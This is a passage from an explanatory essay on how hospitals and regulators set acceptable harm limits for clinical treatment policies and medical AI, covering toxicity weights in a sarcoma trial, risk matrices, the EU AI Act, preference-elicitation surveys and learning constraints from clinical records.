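### From burden to dose

The trial needs to predict the burden at each dose, including doses that nobody has received. Bekele and Thall used a statistical model that estimates how likely each grade of each toxicity is at a given dose. The expected burden is then:

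expected burden at a dose = sum of (weight × probability of that grade at that dose)

To give the model a starting point, the oncologists also named the dose most likely to have produced each of the 16 imaginary results. Bekele and Thall multiplied the variance of the resulting estimates by 16, which gives the real patients' results more influence. After each group of three or four patients, the model updates its estimates, and the next group gets the dose whose expected burden is closest to 3.04. When raising the dose, investigators are not allowed to skip an untried one.

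The first four patients received 400 mg/m² and had burdens of 5, 1, 1 and 0. The model put 700 mg/m² closest to the target, with an expected burden of 3.24, but the rule against skipping meant that the next group got 500. If every listed toxicity of grade 3 or above had counted as dose-limiting, three of those four patients would have had one, and a conventional trial would have lowered the dose. (A protocol can leave low blood counts without fever out of its definition, but then it ignores them altogether.)

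CancerNetwork's *Gemcitabine With EBRT Shows Promise in Soft-Tissue Sarcoma* reports the result of the finished trial, which William Tseng and colleagues published in 2015. They treated 36 patients at doses from 400 to 700 mg/m² and chose 700 as the maximum tolerated dose. At that dose, four patients (24%) had a grade 4 toxicity. The investigators found the method useful but labour-intensive.

The trial shows that a hospital can run a real study this way, and its first four patients show that the choice of method can change what happens to the next four. It doesn't show that 700 was a better dose than a conventional trial would have found, because there was no conventional trial to compare it with. The 24% doesn't help much either, because under the oncologists' own weights a grade 4 toxicity could add either 1 or 6 to a patient's burden.

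### What if the oncologists had chosen other weights?

Bekele and Thall tested this by randomly altering the weights 10,000 times. They moved the highest weight for each toxicity up or down by as much as half and reshuffled the lower ones. In a simulated case where the original weights led to a dose of 500 mg/m², 87.5% of the altered sets led to the same dose, and nearly all the rest to the dose just above or below.

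This is reassuring, but it holds only if the team recalculates the target whenever it changes the weights. Raising all the weights also raises the burdens of the three "repeat" groups, which raises the target. If the team keeps its old limit, that limit won't reflect the new weights.

Bekele and Thall also showed the 16 groups to a fourth sarcoma specialist, who agreed with the others on 13. His answers gave a target of 2.84. Bekele and Thall took the small difference from the others' target as a good sign, but the agreement is weaker than the two averages suggest.

 

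He would have repeated the dose at a burden of 1.25, where two patients had grade 3 dermatitis and two had no side effects. Yet he would have raised it at a burden of 3.00, where all four patients had side effects and one of them had grade 3 dermatitis and two other problems. Those answers are out of order, so by Bekele and Thall's rule they don't fit these weights. The two targets are close partly because one of his "repeat" groups had a very low burden and another had a high one.

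### Taking the weights from past data

Researchers can also estimate weights by regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that best reproduce a known outcome. Lee, Hershman and colleagues (2011) did this in *Toxicity burden score*, using data from a past trial of bortezomib, a drug for blood cancers. Their weights for grades 1 to 4 of neuropathy (nerve damage) were 0.19, 0.64, 1.03 and 2.53. The step from grade 3 to grade 4 adds 1.50, more than the rise from no neuropathy to grade 3.

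Under these weights, a patient with grade 3 neuropathy and grade 4 low platelets (weight 0.85) has a burden of 1.88, less than the 2.53 for a patient with grade 4 neuropathy alone. If severe side effects were simply counted, the first patient would rank as worse off, and on a yes-or-no measure the two would score the same.

Regression spares doctors from inventing weights, but somebody still has to choose the outcome that the weights should reproduce. *Estimating global treatment toxicity burden from adverse‐event data* (Lee, Hershman and colleagues, 2018) used doctors' ratings of whole sets of side effects, from 0 to 10, and applied regression to work out how much each side effect contributed. *A method to summarize toxicity in cancer randomized clinical trials* instead used how often doctors reduced the dose. It compared five sets of weights across 58 trials and preferred the set that tracked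 those reductions best. Dose reduction is a practical measure, but it may miss harms so bad that doctors stop the drug altogether.

The weights also depend on who judges the harms. *A comparison of nurses' and physicians' perception of cancer treatment burden* fitted one equation to nurses' views and another to physicians'. For a patient with grade 3 diarrhoea and grade 4 anaemia, the nurses' equation gives 5.58 and the physicians' gives 4.92. These totals are hard to compare because each equation has its own starting value, but the physicians' equation has no term for grade 3 gut problems, so the diarrhoea adds nothing to its total.

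### Four harms in one cost

The treatment-learning benchmark whose blood-pressure cost appeared in the last section, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, adds four costs together for patients with acute low blood pressure. Each cost is zero on the safe side of its cut-off. Here is one possible patient:

| Harm | Cost beyond the cut-off | Maximum | Patient's value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
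| High mean arterial pressure (mm Hg) | (pressure − 85) / 10 | 2 | 95 | 1 |
| High lactate (mmol/L) | (lactate − 2) / 2 | 2 | 4.0 | 1 |
| Low urine output (mL/kg/hour) | 1.5 × (0.5 − urine) / 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Low oxygen pressure in the arteries (mm Hg) | (60 − oxygen) / 60 | 1 | 60 | 0 |

The total is 2.75, and the learner has to keep the average at or below 0.8. Wang and colleagues say the total ranges from 0 to 5, but the four maximums add up to 6. A patient with a pressure of 105, a lactate of 6, almost no urine and an oxygen pressure of 30 would score 5.5. The mismatch matters little for training, but anyone who uses the stated maximum to work out 0.8 as a share of the worst possible score will get the wrong share.

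The relative weights are a bigger problem. Each 10 mm Hg of excess blood pressure or 2 mmol/L of excess lactate adds one point, but oxygen pressure would have to fall from 60 to zero to add a full point. An oxygen pressure of 30, which is an emergency, adds 0.5. An ordinary blood pressure of 120/80 has a mean of about 93 and adds 0.83. If everything else were normal, the patient with the ordinary blood pressure would be over the limit, while the patient short of oxygen would not.

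Penalizing a blood pressure of 93 makes some sense here. These patients are on drugs that raise blood pressure, and a reading well above the target of 65 to 80 may mean that the dose is too high. But treating that reading as worse than an oxygen pressure of 30 is much harder to defend.

Wang and colleagues chose these rates themselves. They cite clinical standards for the lactate and urine cut-offs, but not for the slopes or the maximums. They justify the blood-pressure term partly on technical grounds, because it stops the multiplier from vanishing when pressure rises above the target. In their sepsis version, the cost is the number of criteria that a patient violates out of three, with equal weights by default. Lactate counts only from 4.0, so a lactate of 3 adds half a point to the cost in one group of patients and nothing in the other.

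Leaving a harm out of a summed cost gives it a weight of zero in that sum. Low blood pressure, the condition that defines the group, is left out in this way. It lowers the reward instead, so a policy can leave patients with low pressure without directly using up any of its allowance.

The benchmark is still useful for comparing algorithms, which is its purpose. But it would be a mistake to copy its cost into a hospital system just because the formula was published. A sensible first check, which Bekele and Thall used, is to describe a dozen or so patients, sort them by total cost, and ask clinicians whether the order looks right.

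### A separate limit for each harm

The obvious way to avoid rates of exchange is not to add the harms. Each harm gets its own cost and its own limit:

maximise *R*(π) subject to *C*₁(π) ≤ *d*₁, *C*₂(π) ≤ *d*₂, and so on

If each harm has its own limit, nobody has to decide how many cases of nausea equal one case of kidney failure, and an outsider can check each limit separately. This is often the better choice for a short list of serious harms.

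Setting a separate limit for each harm has drawbacks. If four harms each reach their limit of 5%, the share of patients who suffer at least one of them could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, depending on how much the harms overlap. Every added limit also makes it more likely that no available policy can meet them all. Separate limits also rule out trades that almost everybody would accept. Suppose the limits are 2% for serious bleeding and 10% for severe nausea. A policy that causes bleeding in 2% of patients and nausea in 10% passes, while one that causes bleeding in 0.5% and nausea in 11% fails.

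Setting several limits still implies rates of exchange between harms, because the learner has a multiplier for each limit. If the multiplier is 4 for nausea and 2 for kidney failure, the hospital is in effect treating a percentage point of nausea as twice as bad as one of kidney failure. That's a useful warning that the nausea limit is too tight or the kidney limit too loose.

### A strict order of priority

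Another option is to rank the harms and compare policies on the worst one first. The next harm on the list matters only if two policies tie.

Some toxicity scores work roughly like this within a single patient. The Toxicity Index, which the CAR-T study used, sorts a patient's grades from worst to mildest and gives each one a smaller weight than the one before:

index = *X*₁ + *X*₂ / (1 + *X*₁) + *X*₃ / ((1 + *X*₁)(1 + *X*₂)) + …

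A patient with three grade 3 toxicities scores 3 + 0.75 + 0.19 = 3.94. The total never reaches 4 no matter how many more grade 3 toxicities we add, so a single grade 4 toxicity always ranks higher. *Adaptive Estimation of Personalized Maximum Tolerated Dose* uses a score with a similar property, in which all the patient's other toxicities together add less than one step to the worst grade.

Such scores are harder to explain. *Evaluating treatment tolerability using the toxicity index with patient-reported outcomes data* (2021) found the index useful for ranking patients but concluded that it still needs a clear meaning for clinicians and patients. The index also gives priority to the worst toxicity only within one patient. If a trial averages the index, four patients who each have one mild toxicity together count the same as one patient with a single life-threatening toxicity.

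Applying a strict order to whole policies avoids that, but it leads to absurd choices. Suppose one policy causes kidney failure in 1.00% of patients and severe nausea in 10%, while another causes kidney failure in 0.99% and severe nausea in 90%. The strict order picks the second. With real data, the difference of 0.01 percentage points would probably be noise, and because two policies almost never tie exactly on kidney failure, nausea would almost never affect the choice.

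### Can many mild harms outweigh a grave one?

People who prefer separate limits or a strict order usually worry that, in a sum, enough lesser harms can equal a severe one. With the sarcoma weights, twelve patients with grade 3 fatigue count the same as one patient with grade 4 liver toxicity. Some published scores require far fewer lesser harms to equal a severe one. *The Weighted Toxicity Score* uses the grade itself as the weight, so four mild side effects equal one that threatens a patient's life. The stated reason for this choice is that it gave the lowest variance of the schemes examined, which has no bearing on whether the exchange is acceptable.

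The sarcoma oncologists did accept some exchanges of this kind. In one of their imaginary groups, one patient had grade 4 low blood counts with fever, another had grade 4 dermatitis, and two had no problems. In another, all four patients had milder problems. Both groups had an average burden of 3.00, and the oncologists would have repeated the dose after either. The fourth specialist would have raised the dose after the milder group. Every group had only four patients, so nobody had to say whether twelve exhausted patients are as bad as one with a failing liver.

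Within a single patient, the sarcoma weights largely prevent mild harms from outweighing a grave one. Fatigue, nausea and low blood counts without fever add up to 4.5 even if all three are at grade 4, which is still below the 6 for grade 4 dermatitis. But there is no such ceiling across patients or over time. In the hypotension benchmark, 48 hours at a mean pressure of 95 score the same as eight hours at the maximum of all four harms. If we raise the weight of the grave harm, it takes more mild harm to outweigh it, but if we raise it far enough, the mild harms stop mattering.

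A better reply is that mild harms sometimes should outweigh a grave one. Hospitals give treatments with a small risk of serious harm to relieve widespread lesser suffering, and a rule against this would forbid much of ordinary medicine. The objection is therefore strongest against particular exchange rates between harms, and against sums that nobody has tested on cases with many mildly affected patients.

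For most systems, it makes sense to combine the two approaches, using a weighted sum for harms that clinicians are willing to trade and a separate limit for each harm they will not trade. In the sarcoma trial, that might mean a target burden of 3.04 plus a cap on the share of patients with grade 4 liver toxicity. Below the cap, twelve cases of fatigue would still count the same as one case of liver toxicity. Once the trial reached the cap, no reduction in fatigue could justify another case.

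## Who sets the limit, and how their judgement is obtained

Three oncologists supplied the severity weights for the sarcoma trial, and the researchers who built the treatment-learning benchmark supplied their own. When a company sells a system to hospitals, laws and technical standards mostly leave these choices to the company.

### The manufacturer writes its own criteria

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, contains no acceptable level of risk. Clause 4.2 instead tells the manufacturer's top management to write a policy for establishing one. Bills (2020), in *ISO TR 24971:2020*, explains the clause after more than 20 years on the committee responsible for it. The company must base its criteria on the regulations and standards that apply, and must consider the state of the art and the known concerns of stakeholders. ("State of the art" here means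 accepted good practice, which may be well behind the newest technology.)

A criterion expresses a policy as a number. For example, a company's policy might be that its device must cause no more deaths than the treatment it replaces. The criterion might then be 2 deaths per 1,000 patients, and it would change if the older treatment became safer. Bills complains that many companies skipped the policy and drew a chart with a line through it. Some used one chart for all their devices, although different classes of device clearly need different levels.

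Patients come into this process only as stakeholders. Bills suggests learning stakeholders' concerns from focus groups and from experts in the product's use. The manufacturer must consider those concerns, but the clause doesn't require it to adopt the level of risk that patients would choose.

In June 2026, ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, a supplement on machine learning (ISO, 2026). BSI, the British standards body, lists its subjects as including bias, training data, explainability, retraining, autonomy and model drift (a decline in performance as conditions change). The supplement seems to add nothing about who has the authority to set limits, since on this point the final draft, which ISO put to a vote in February, only repeats that top management must define the policy.

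The draft does include a useful rule that manufacturers should fix a device's acceptance criteria, the results it must achieve in testing, at the start of development so that test results can't influence the choice. The draft keeps these criteria separate from those for acceptable risk, but the reasoning applies to both, because a team that has just measured 8% will find it hard to set the limit at 6%.

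The supplement doesn't apply to devices that use large language models or other generative AI. A company that builds a device on a language model can still follow ISO 14971, but it has to work out for itself how the standard's general rules apply.

### Placing a hazard in a matrix

England's health service has its own standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy them. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells both groups to carry out a risk assessment, so a hospital has to judge the risk itself as well as read the manufacturer's assessment.

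According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health bodies must "have regard to" the current 2018 versions of these standards. Parliament has since strengthened the duty for information standards to "must comply" and allowed them to bind IT suppliers too, but NHS England expects to use those powers only when it revises the standards.

In an assessment of this kind, staff rate the severity and the likelihood of each hazard and then look up a score. NHS Digital & PRSB's *Clinical Safety Case Report* (2018) follows the method for a new standard on children's health records. PRSB is the Professional Record Standards Body, which helped to write the record standard. The team used this matrix:

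| Severity | Very low likelihood | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Significant | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Considerable | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Major | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Catastrophic | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

A score of 5 is unacceptable, and a 4 must be reduced. A 3 is acceptable only if further reduction is impractical. A 2 is acceptable if further reduction is impractical or would cost more than it is worth. A 1 needs no action.

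One hazard was that staff would identify and treat the wrong patient. It scored 4 at first. The team then called for systems to use each patient's NHS number, taken from a national database, and lowered the score to 3. Severity stayed the same, so only the likelihood fell. If we place the hazard in the Major row, which includes the death of one patient, it moved from High to either Medium or Low.

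To accept a remaining risk scored 3, the team also had to argue that nobody could practically reduce it further. Another hazard, that organisations would fail to adopt the record standard, also ended at 3. The team said the only realistic step left was a new law, which it judged impractical.

Five people attended the three-hour workshop that reviewed the hazards: a clinical safety officer, a safety engineer, a GP, a paediatrician and a business analysis manager. Nobody attended as a parent or patient. This panel may be good enough for judging mistakes in a record's headings, but it would be a weak basis for deciding how much bleeding patients should accept.

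### Why a matrix makes a poor limit

The likelihood categories have no percentages attached. "Low" means that harm could occur but on the great majority of occasions will not, which fits both a 5% chance and a 0.1% chance. In the Major row, both score 3. A team could therefore make a system fifty times safer without changing its score, and no score corresponds to a limit of 5%.

A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order, as Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* In the NHS matrix, suppose one hazard has a 4% chance of killing one patient and another has a 0.1% chance of killing two. Both likelihoods are rated Low. The first hazard's severity is Major, so it scores 3. The second's is Catastrophic because it affects more than one patient, so it scores 4. The expected number of deaths is 0.04 for the first and 0.002 for the second, so the hazard with the lower score is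 twenty times worse by that measure. For the two hazards to be equally bad, two deaths in one accident would have to be forty times as bad as one. Some people think two deaths are more than twice as bad, but few would say forty times.

Scores also depend on how a team divides up its hazards. A single Major hazard with a High likelihood scores 4 and must be reduced. If the team splits it into three causes, each with a Medium likelihood, each scores 3 and may be left as it is, and the matrix has no way to combine them.

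Bills also criticises how charts of this sort use the term "as low as reasonably practicable". The term is a rule for deciding when to stop reducing a risk, and it requires an argument about each possible control, but many companies use it to label the middle band, as if it were a range of scores.

NHS England acknowledges that its current standards don't adequately address AI. The 11 focus groups it held in 2025 supported keeping the standards mandatory but named AI governance among the gaps. A consultation on revising the standards, announced in the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management*, closed on 11 September 2026.

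A matrix is still a reasonable way to sort hazards and decide which to work on first. To get a limit from it, a team would have to attach rates to the words, for example by defining Low as fewer than 1 in 100 treated patients a year.

### "As far as possible" or "reasonable"

Article 9(5) of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires the *residual risk* of a high-risk AI system to be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the provider has put its controls in place. The provider must also eliminate or reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design and development. It must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined beforehand, but the Act doesn't supply the thresholds.

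These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In the Act as adopted, the second group includes many medical devices.

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act set a stricter test: it required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" and did not mention cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, argued that this was unworkable, drawing much of their evidence from medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to a version of ISO 14971 that let manufacturers weigh costs, and the European edition then ruled out economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices reported that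 nobody knew where to stop reducing risk. One piece of advice to manufacturers was to put any economic analysis in a separate document.

Bills, writing as a practitioner, reaches the same view. A manufacturer can hardly prove that it has done everything possible, because it can always add one more control with a tiny benefit. In practice, according to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, assessors accept state-of-the-art measures as proof. Ordinary industry practice then sets the limit, although the law seemed to demand more.

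Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer a reasonableness test from negligence law. Applying it means weighing how likely and how severe the harm is, what a precaution would cost, and how much the precaution would reduce the usefulness of the activity. They give the example of an electrosurgical unit, which cuts tissue with electric current. Lowering its power reduces the risk of injury, but below a certain level the device no longer works.

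The invented hospital with three policies shows how the tests differ. Policy B harms 3% of patients with a benefit of 8, and policy C harms 1% with a benefit of 5. "As far as possible", read literally, requires C, even if its benefit were only 0.5. EU medical device law is softer and says that reducing risk must not worsen the ratio of benefit to risk. Taken as arithmetic, this also selects C, because the benefit per percentage point of harm is 2.67 under B and 5 under C.

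Under a test of reasonableness, somebody has to decide how much a percentage point of harm matters. Moving from B to C costs 1.5 units of benefit per point of harm avoided. If a committee thinks that avoiding a point is worth 1 unit, weighing costs and benefits equally favours B. Fraser and Bello y Villarino recommend a more cautious test, the British rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that rule, a precaution can be left out only when its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A cost 1.5 times the value of the harm avoided probably isn't grossly disproportionate, so this rule would favour C.

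A reasonableness standard therefore still requires a value judgement, which Fraser and Bello y Villarino treat as the main objection to their own proposal. Courts find such judgements hard, and companies have a financial interest in resolving every doubt in favour of lower costs. They answer that the "as far as possible" standard requires the same judgement but leaves it hidden in industry practice, where nobody has to defend it. They also want affected groups to take part and regulators with political legitimacy to guide the decisions.

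The case against the literal wording is convincing, since no company reduces risk without any regard to cost, and requiring companies to do so encourages concealment. The alternative depends much more on regulators writing the guidance, because without it "reasonable" means whatever the provider can justify.

The final Act requires providers to address only risks that they can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or technical information, as EU governments had proposed. The phrase "technically feasible" comes from the European Parliament. The Parliament also wanted the acceptability judgement to be reasonable, and wanted outside experts and stakeholders to take part where relevant, but the final residual-risk test omits the wording for both.

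### Who has the right to decide

Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that choosing a metric, combining several risks into one figure and settling conflicts between values are moral and political choices, just as setting the acceptable level of risk is. They argue that people who make these choices for everyone else need democratic legitimacy. Yet under the EU AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems assess their own conformity with its requirements.

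Their main concern is with fundamental rights such as privacy and non-discrimination, where people disagree about what the right means. The argument also applies to clinical limits such as a blood-pressure cut-off. Doctors can investigate which pressures damage organs, but that research can't determine how many patients a hospital may allow to fall below the cut-off in exchange for better survival.

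Voting on every cut-off would be impractical for a parliament. It would be more workable for a public body to specify whom a developer must consult, which choices the developer must publish and who may overrule the developer's decisions. The developer could still propose the number.

At present the developer often sets the limit by default. The MHRA (2026), which regulates medical devices in the UK, confirmed in July that AI scribes fall outside device law in Great Britain if they only transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters, or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. Tools that support diagnosis or treatment, or place orders without review, count as devices. An exempt scribe that sometimes leaves a drug allergy out of its summary could contribute to serious harm. Device law sets no acceptable rate for such omissions, so the developer picks one, perhaps without noticing,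 unless the hospital asks for a lower one.

The rules may change again soon. *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports that the UK government has accepted all 44 recommendations for a new framework on AI in healthcare, including staged authorisation and closer monitoring after a product reaches the market.

### Asking experts

Whoever has the authority to set the limit still needs a way to arrive at a number. Asking a few experts in a meeting is quick, but senior or talkative members can dominate, and a vague consensus may hide disagreement.

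More formal panels try to prevent this. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes one common design. Each panellist, usually one of nine, privately rates how appropriate a treatment is for a described patient, from 1 to 9. The panel then meets, sees the spread of ratings, discusses them and rates again, but members don't have to agree. In a panel of nine, the organisers record disagreement if at least three members rate the treatment from 1 to 3 and at least three rate it from 7 to 9.

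A hospital could use the same procedure for limits by describing policies with harm rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 8% and asking for a rating of each. If ratings of the 5% policy are split, the hospital should report the split, because an average would hide it.

Panels are well suited to questions of fact, such as how long an organ can tolerate low pressure. They have less authority on how much risk is worth taking, because most panellists won't experience the harm.

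### The standard gamble

The *standard gamble* measures how bad a state of health is by the risk of death a person would take to escape it. Suppose an interviewer asks a patient to imagine living with the effects of a stroke that has left her unable to walk without help. The interviewer then offers an imaginary treatment that restores full health with probability *p* and otherwise kills her at once. She accepts at *p* = 0.99, refuses at 0.70, and can't choose at 0.80.

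On a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0, she therefore values this state at 0.80. Being disabled in this way is a loss of 0.20, a fifth of the loss from death.

We can turn her answer into a limit. Suppose 10 in 100 patients will have this stroke without treatment, and a drug prevents all the strokes but kills a share *r* of the patients who take it. Everyone else stays in full health. The average values are:

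without the drug: 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.98

with the drug: (1 − *r*) × 1 + *r* × 0 = 1 − *r*

The two are equal at *r* = 0.02, so her *maximum acceptable risk* of death from the drug is 2%. At that risk, the drug does her no good on balance. A hospital should therefore treat 2% as a ceiling and look for a risk well below it, particularly if another treatment exists.

The ceiling also depends heavily on her answer. If she had hesitated at 0.90 instead of 0.80, the ceiling would fall from 2% to 1%. Many people find it hard to tell such probabilities apart. Many are also reluctant to gamble with their lives at all, so the standard gamble tends to give disabling states higher values than methods that involve no risk. Higher values lead to stricter limits on treatments that prevent those states.

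The wording of a question can also change the answer. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, asked patients, doctors and students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery carried a risk of immediate death but offered better long-term survival. When the question gave the chances of living, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% when it gave the same figures as chances of dying. The doctors were affected too. A survey used to set a limit should present the risk both ways to check how far the answer moves.

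### Patients and doctors give different answers

The *threshold technique* is more direct. An interviewer describes a treatment with a fixed benefit and raises the risk until the person refuses the treatment. If someone accepts a 5% risk of bleeding and refuses 6%, their maximum acceptable risk lies between the two. The method is easy to explain, but it handles one risk at a time, and answers may depend on the risk the interviewer starts with.

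Devereaux, Anderson and colleagues (2001) used a version of it in *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation in patients with atrial fibrillation*. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. The drug warfarin prevents many of these strokes but makes serious bleeding more likely. The researchers interviewed 63 doctors who treated the condition and 61 patients at high risk of developing it.

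On average, the patients would accept 17.4 extra serious bleeds per 100 people over two years in return for warfarin's protection, while the doctors would accept 10.3 on their patients' behalf. The patients would take the drug if it prevented an average of at least 1.8 strokes per 100 people, compared with 2.5 for the doctors.

If the hospital had to cap bleeding for a program that prescribes warfarin, asking patients instead of doctors could raise the cap from about 10% to about 17%. Neither group is simply right. The doctors had seen serious bleeds and may have felt more responsible for a bleed they caused than for a stroke they failed to prevent, which can look like bad luck. The patients had more at stake but were imagining both outcomes, and people who live with a disability often rate it as less bad than people who imagine it do.

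The patients also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 7.1 bleeds, the same size as the gap between the two groups' averages. A single limit would therefore be too strict for many patients and too loose for many others. When a decision concerns one patient, it may be better to ask that patient and keep the hospital's limit as an outer boundary.

### A survey that a regulator used

In a *discrete-choice experiment*, people choose repeatedly between two imaginary treatments that differ in several ways. Researchers fit a statistical model to estimate how much each feature contributed to the choices. Suppose that, in the fitted model, reducing pain from moderate to mild adds 0.6 points to a treatment's score, and each percentage point of infection risk subtracts 0.15. The maximum acceptable increase in infection risk for that pain relief is 0.6 / 0.15 = 4 percentage points. This assumes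 that every additional percentage point of risk matters equally, which researchers can check by including several levels of risk.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used this method for obesity devices. Ho, Gonzalez and colleagues surveyed 540 American adults with a body mass index of at least 30 (*Incorporating patient-preference evidence into regulatory decision making*, 2015). The respondents chose between imaginary devices that differed in the amount and duration of weight loss, side effects, the risk of death and other features.

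The team used the answers to build a calculator that estimates either the smallest weight loss patients would require for a given set of risks, or the highest risk of death they would accept for a given weight loss. For a device with a 0.01% risk of death, a risk-tolerant patient would require a loss of about 10% of body weight lasting five years. The calculator separates risk-tolerant patients from more cautious ones, so the regulator can consider a device that only some people would want.

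In January 2015 the FDA approved the Maestro system, an implant that blocks signals in a nerve between the brain and the stomach. *Effect of Reversible Intermittent Intra-abdominal Vagal Nerve Blockade on Morbid Obesity* (Ikramuddin, Blackstone and colleagues, 2014) reported a trial of the implant in 239 people, some of whom received an inactive device. After a year, those with the working implant had lost 24.4% of their excess weight and the others 15.9%. The difference of 8.5 percentage points missed the trial's target of 10. The FDA still approved the implant, citing the survey as evidence that some patients would accept its risks for the weight loss it offered. An advisory committee had also concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks for suitable patients.

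This is a rare case in which patients' stated preferences contributed to a real decision on a medical device. However, the survey and the trial match only loosely. Patients with the working implant lost 9.2% of their total body weight in a year, close to the 10% in the calculator's example, but the example requires the loss to last five years. Patients with the inactive device lost 6.0%, so the implant itself may account for only about 3 percentage points. The survey makes it plausible that some informed patients would choose the implant, but it doesn't establish that the trial's target was too strict.

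### Inferring the constraint from records

Surveys are slow, and doctors can't always explain the rules they follow. Machine-learning researchers have therefore tried to infer constraints from behaviour. In *inverse constrained reinforcement learning*, which Liu and colleagues review, researchers start with a reward and records of experts at work, then look for a constraint that would explain why the experts passed up some of the reward.

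A typical program first trains a policy to pursue the reward and compares the policy's choices with the experts'. It then assigns a higher cost to choices that the policy makes often and the experts avoid, and trains the policy again under the new cost. It repeats these steps until the policy behaves like the experts. For example, if the policy keeps recommending very high vasopressor doses and doctors almost never give them, the program assigns those doses a higher cost.

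Fang and colleagues designed the Constraint Transformer for sepsis records. A *transformer* is a neural network that can use earlier items in a sequence when it processes the current one. The Constraint Transformer estimates cost from a patient's past and present readings and doses, and gives more weight to the moments that seem critical. This suits hazards such as a sudden change in dose.

The records contain few examples of what an unsafe program would do, and nobody can test one on patients to find out. Fang and colleagues therefore trained a second model to generate imaginary treatment sequences, including unsafe ones, and used them to teach the first model what to penalise. They report that the learned penalty identified unsafe states and that policies trained with it came closer to treatment patterns associated with lower mortality.

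When Fang and colleagues evaluated the method, they reintroduced human judgement by counting unsafe behaviour with cut-offs that people had chosen. One was 0.75 mcg/kg/min for sudden changes in dose, which was poorly supported.

### Learning from labels still requires a limit

Another approach is to show people examples of what a program does and ask them to label each one safe or unsafe. Reddy Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in constrained RL*, tested this on simulated robots and driving. Their evaluator can label a whole stretch of behaviour at once, which takes less time than labelling every moment.

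It is hard to tell which moment made a stretch unsafe. The method initially gives every moment the label of its stretch and treats the mistaken labels as noise. If a situation appears in ten stretches and only two are unsafe, it is probably harmless, but if nine are unsafe, it probably helps make them unsafe. To save effort, people mainly label stretches in which the program does something new.

The program learns the cost, *C*(π), from these labels, but the designer still has to supply *d*, the amount of cost to allow. A clinician who labels a pressure of 50 as unsafe has helped to define the harmful event, but hasn't said whether 1% or 10% of patients may experience it.

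Expert records don't fully determine the limit either. The constraint *C*(π) ≤ 0.05 permits exactly the same policies as 2*C*(π) ≤ 0.10, so behaviour alone can't determine the scale of a learned cost, and researchers have to fix the scale or the limit themselves. A hospital can't interpret a learned limit of 0.10 until somebody translates it into a count of events.

### Does learning from practice copy its errors?

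Doctors' occasional mistakes are a smaller problem for learning constraints from records than one might expect. If one doctor in a thousand gives ten times the intended dose, such doses will be very rare in the records, and the program will probably penalize them.

Methods that learn limits from past decisions measure how common a decision is, given the reward, which is an imperfect guide to how dangerous it is. In the sepsis records, doctors left a blood pressure below 55 mm Hg essentially untreated more than half the time, although the clinicians advising Festor and colleagues had called this unsafe. A program that learned from those records would probably treat that decision as permitted. The opposite error can also happen. Doctors seldom give high vasopressor doses when pressure is already above 95, so the program may learn to forbid them, even for the few patients with brain haemorrhages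 who need them.

Learning only from patients who survived removes some bad decisions but can make others look safe. The patients whose low pressure went untreated tended to have less organ damage, so they were probably more likely to survive whatever the doctors did. Selecting survivors could therefore strengthen the impression that untreated low pressure is harmless.

The choice of reward can also lead the program to wrong conclusions. Suppose a ward avoids a drug because it is expensive or out of stock. If the reward leaves out price and supply, the program may infer that the doctors avoid the drug because it is dangerous.

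The objection therefore rules out using a learned constraint as it stands, but the method can still help people find rules that they follow without stating them. A hospital could list the cases where the learned constraint and its clinicians' written rules disagree, and put them to a panel that includes patients. For untreated low pressure, the panel would need the patients' full histories to decide whether the doctors were tolerating a harmless reading or missing a dangerous one.

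## Choosing the number

Once a hospital has named the harmful event and settled who may decide, someone still has to choose the number. They can use the current rate of harm caused by clinicians, adopt a rate that a profession already accepts, or decide how much worse one kind of error is than another and calculate the number from that.

### No more harm than clinicians cause now

Jia's team based their limit on current practice, requiring their sepsis program's sudden dose changes to stay close to those of clinicians. This rule is attractive because the figure is already in the hospital's records and doctors already keep to it, which suggests the limit is feasible. It is also easy to explain, and few patients would object to the principle that a new program shouldn't harm more people than the old arrangement did.

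A limit of "no more deaths than now" depends on the hospital, because current death rates differ. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a sepsis alert at four US health systems. At the University of Michigan, 97 of 1,345 hospital stays with sepsis ended in death, or 7%. At Oregon Health & Science University, 309 of 2,326 did, or 13%. The limit would therefore be almost twice as loose in Oregon. Oregon's patients with sepsis stayed a median of 11 days, compared with 7.5 in Michigan, so the higher death rate may reflect sicker patients rather than worse care. A limit based on another hospital's death rate therefore also depends on that hospital's mix of patients.

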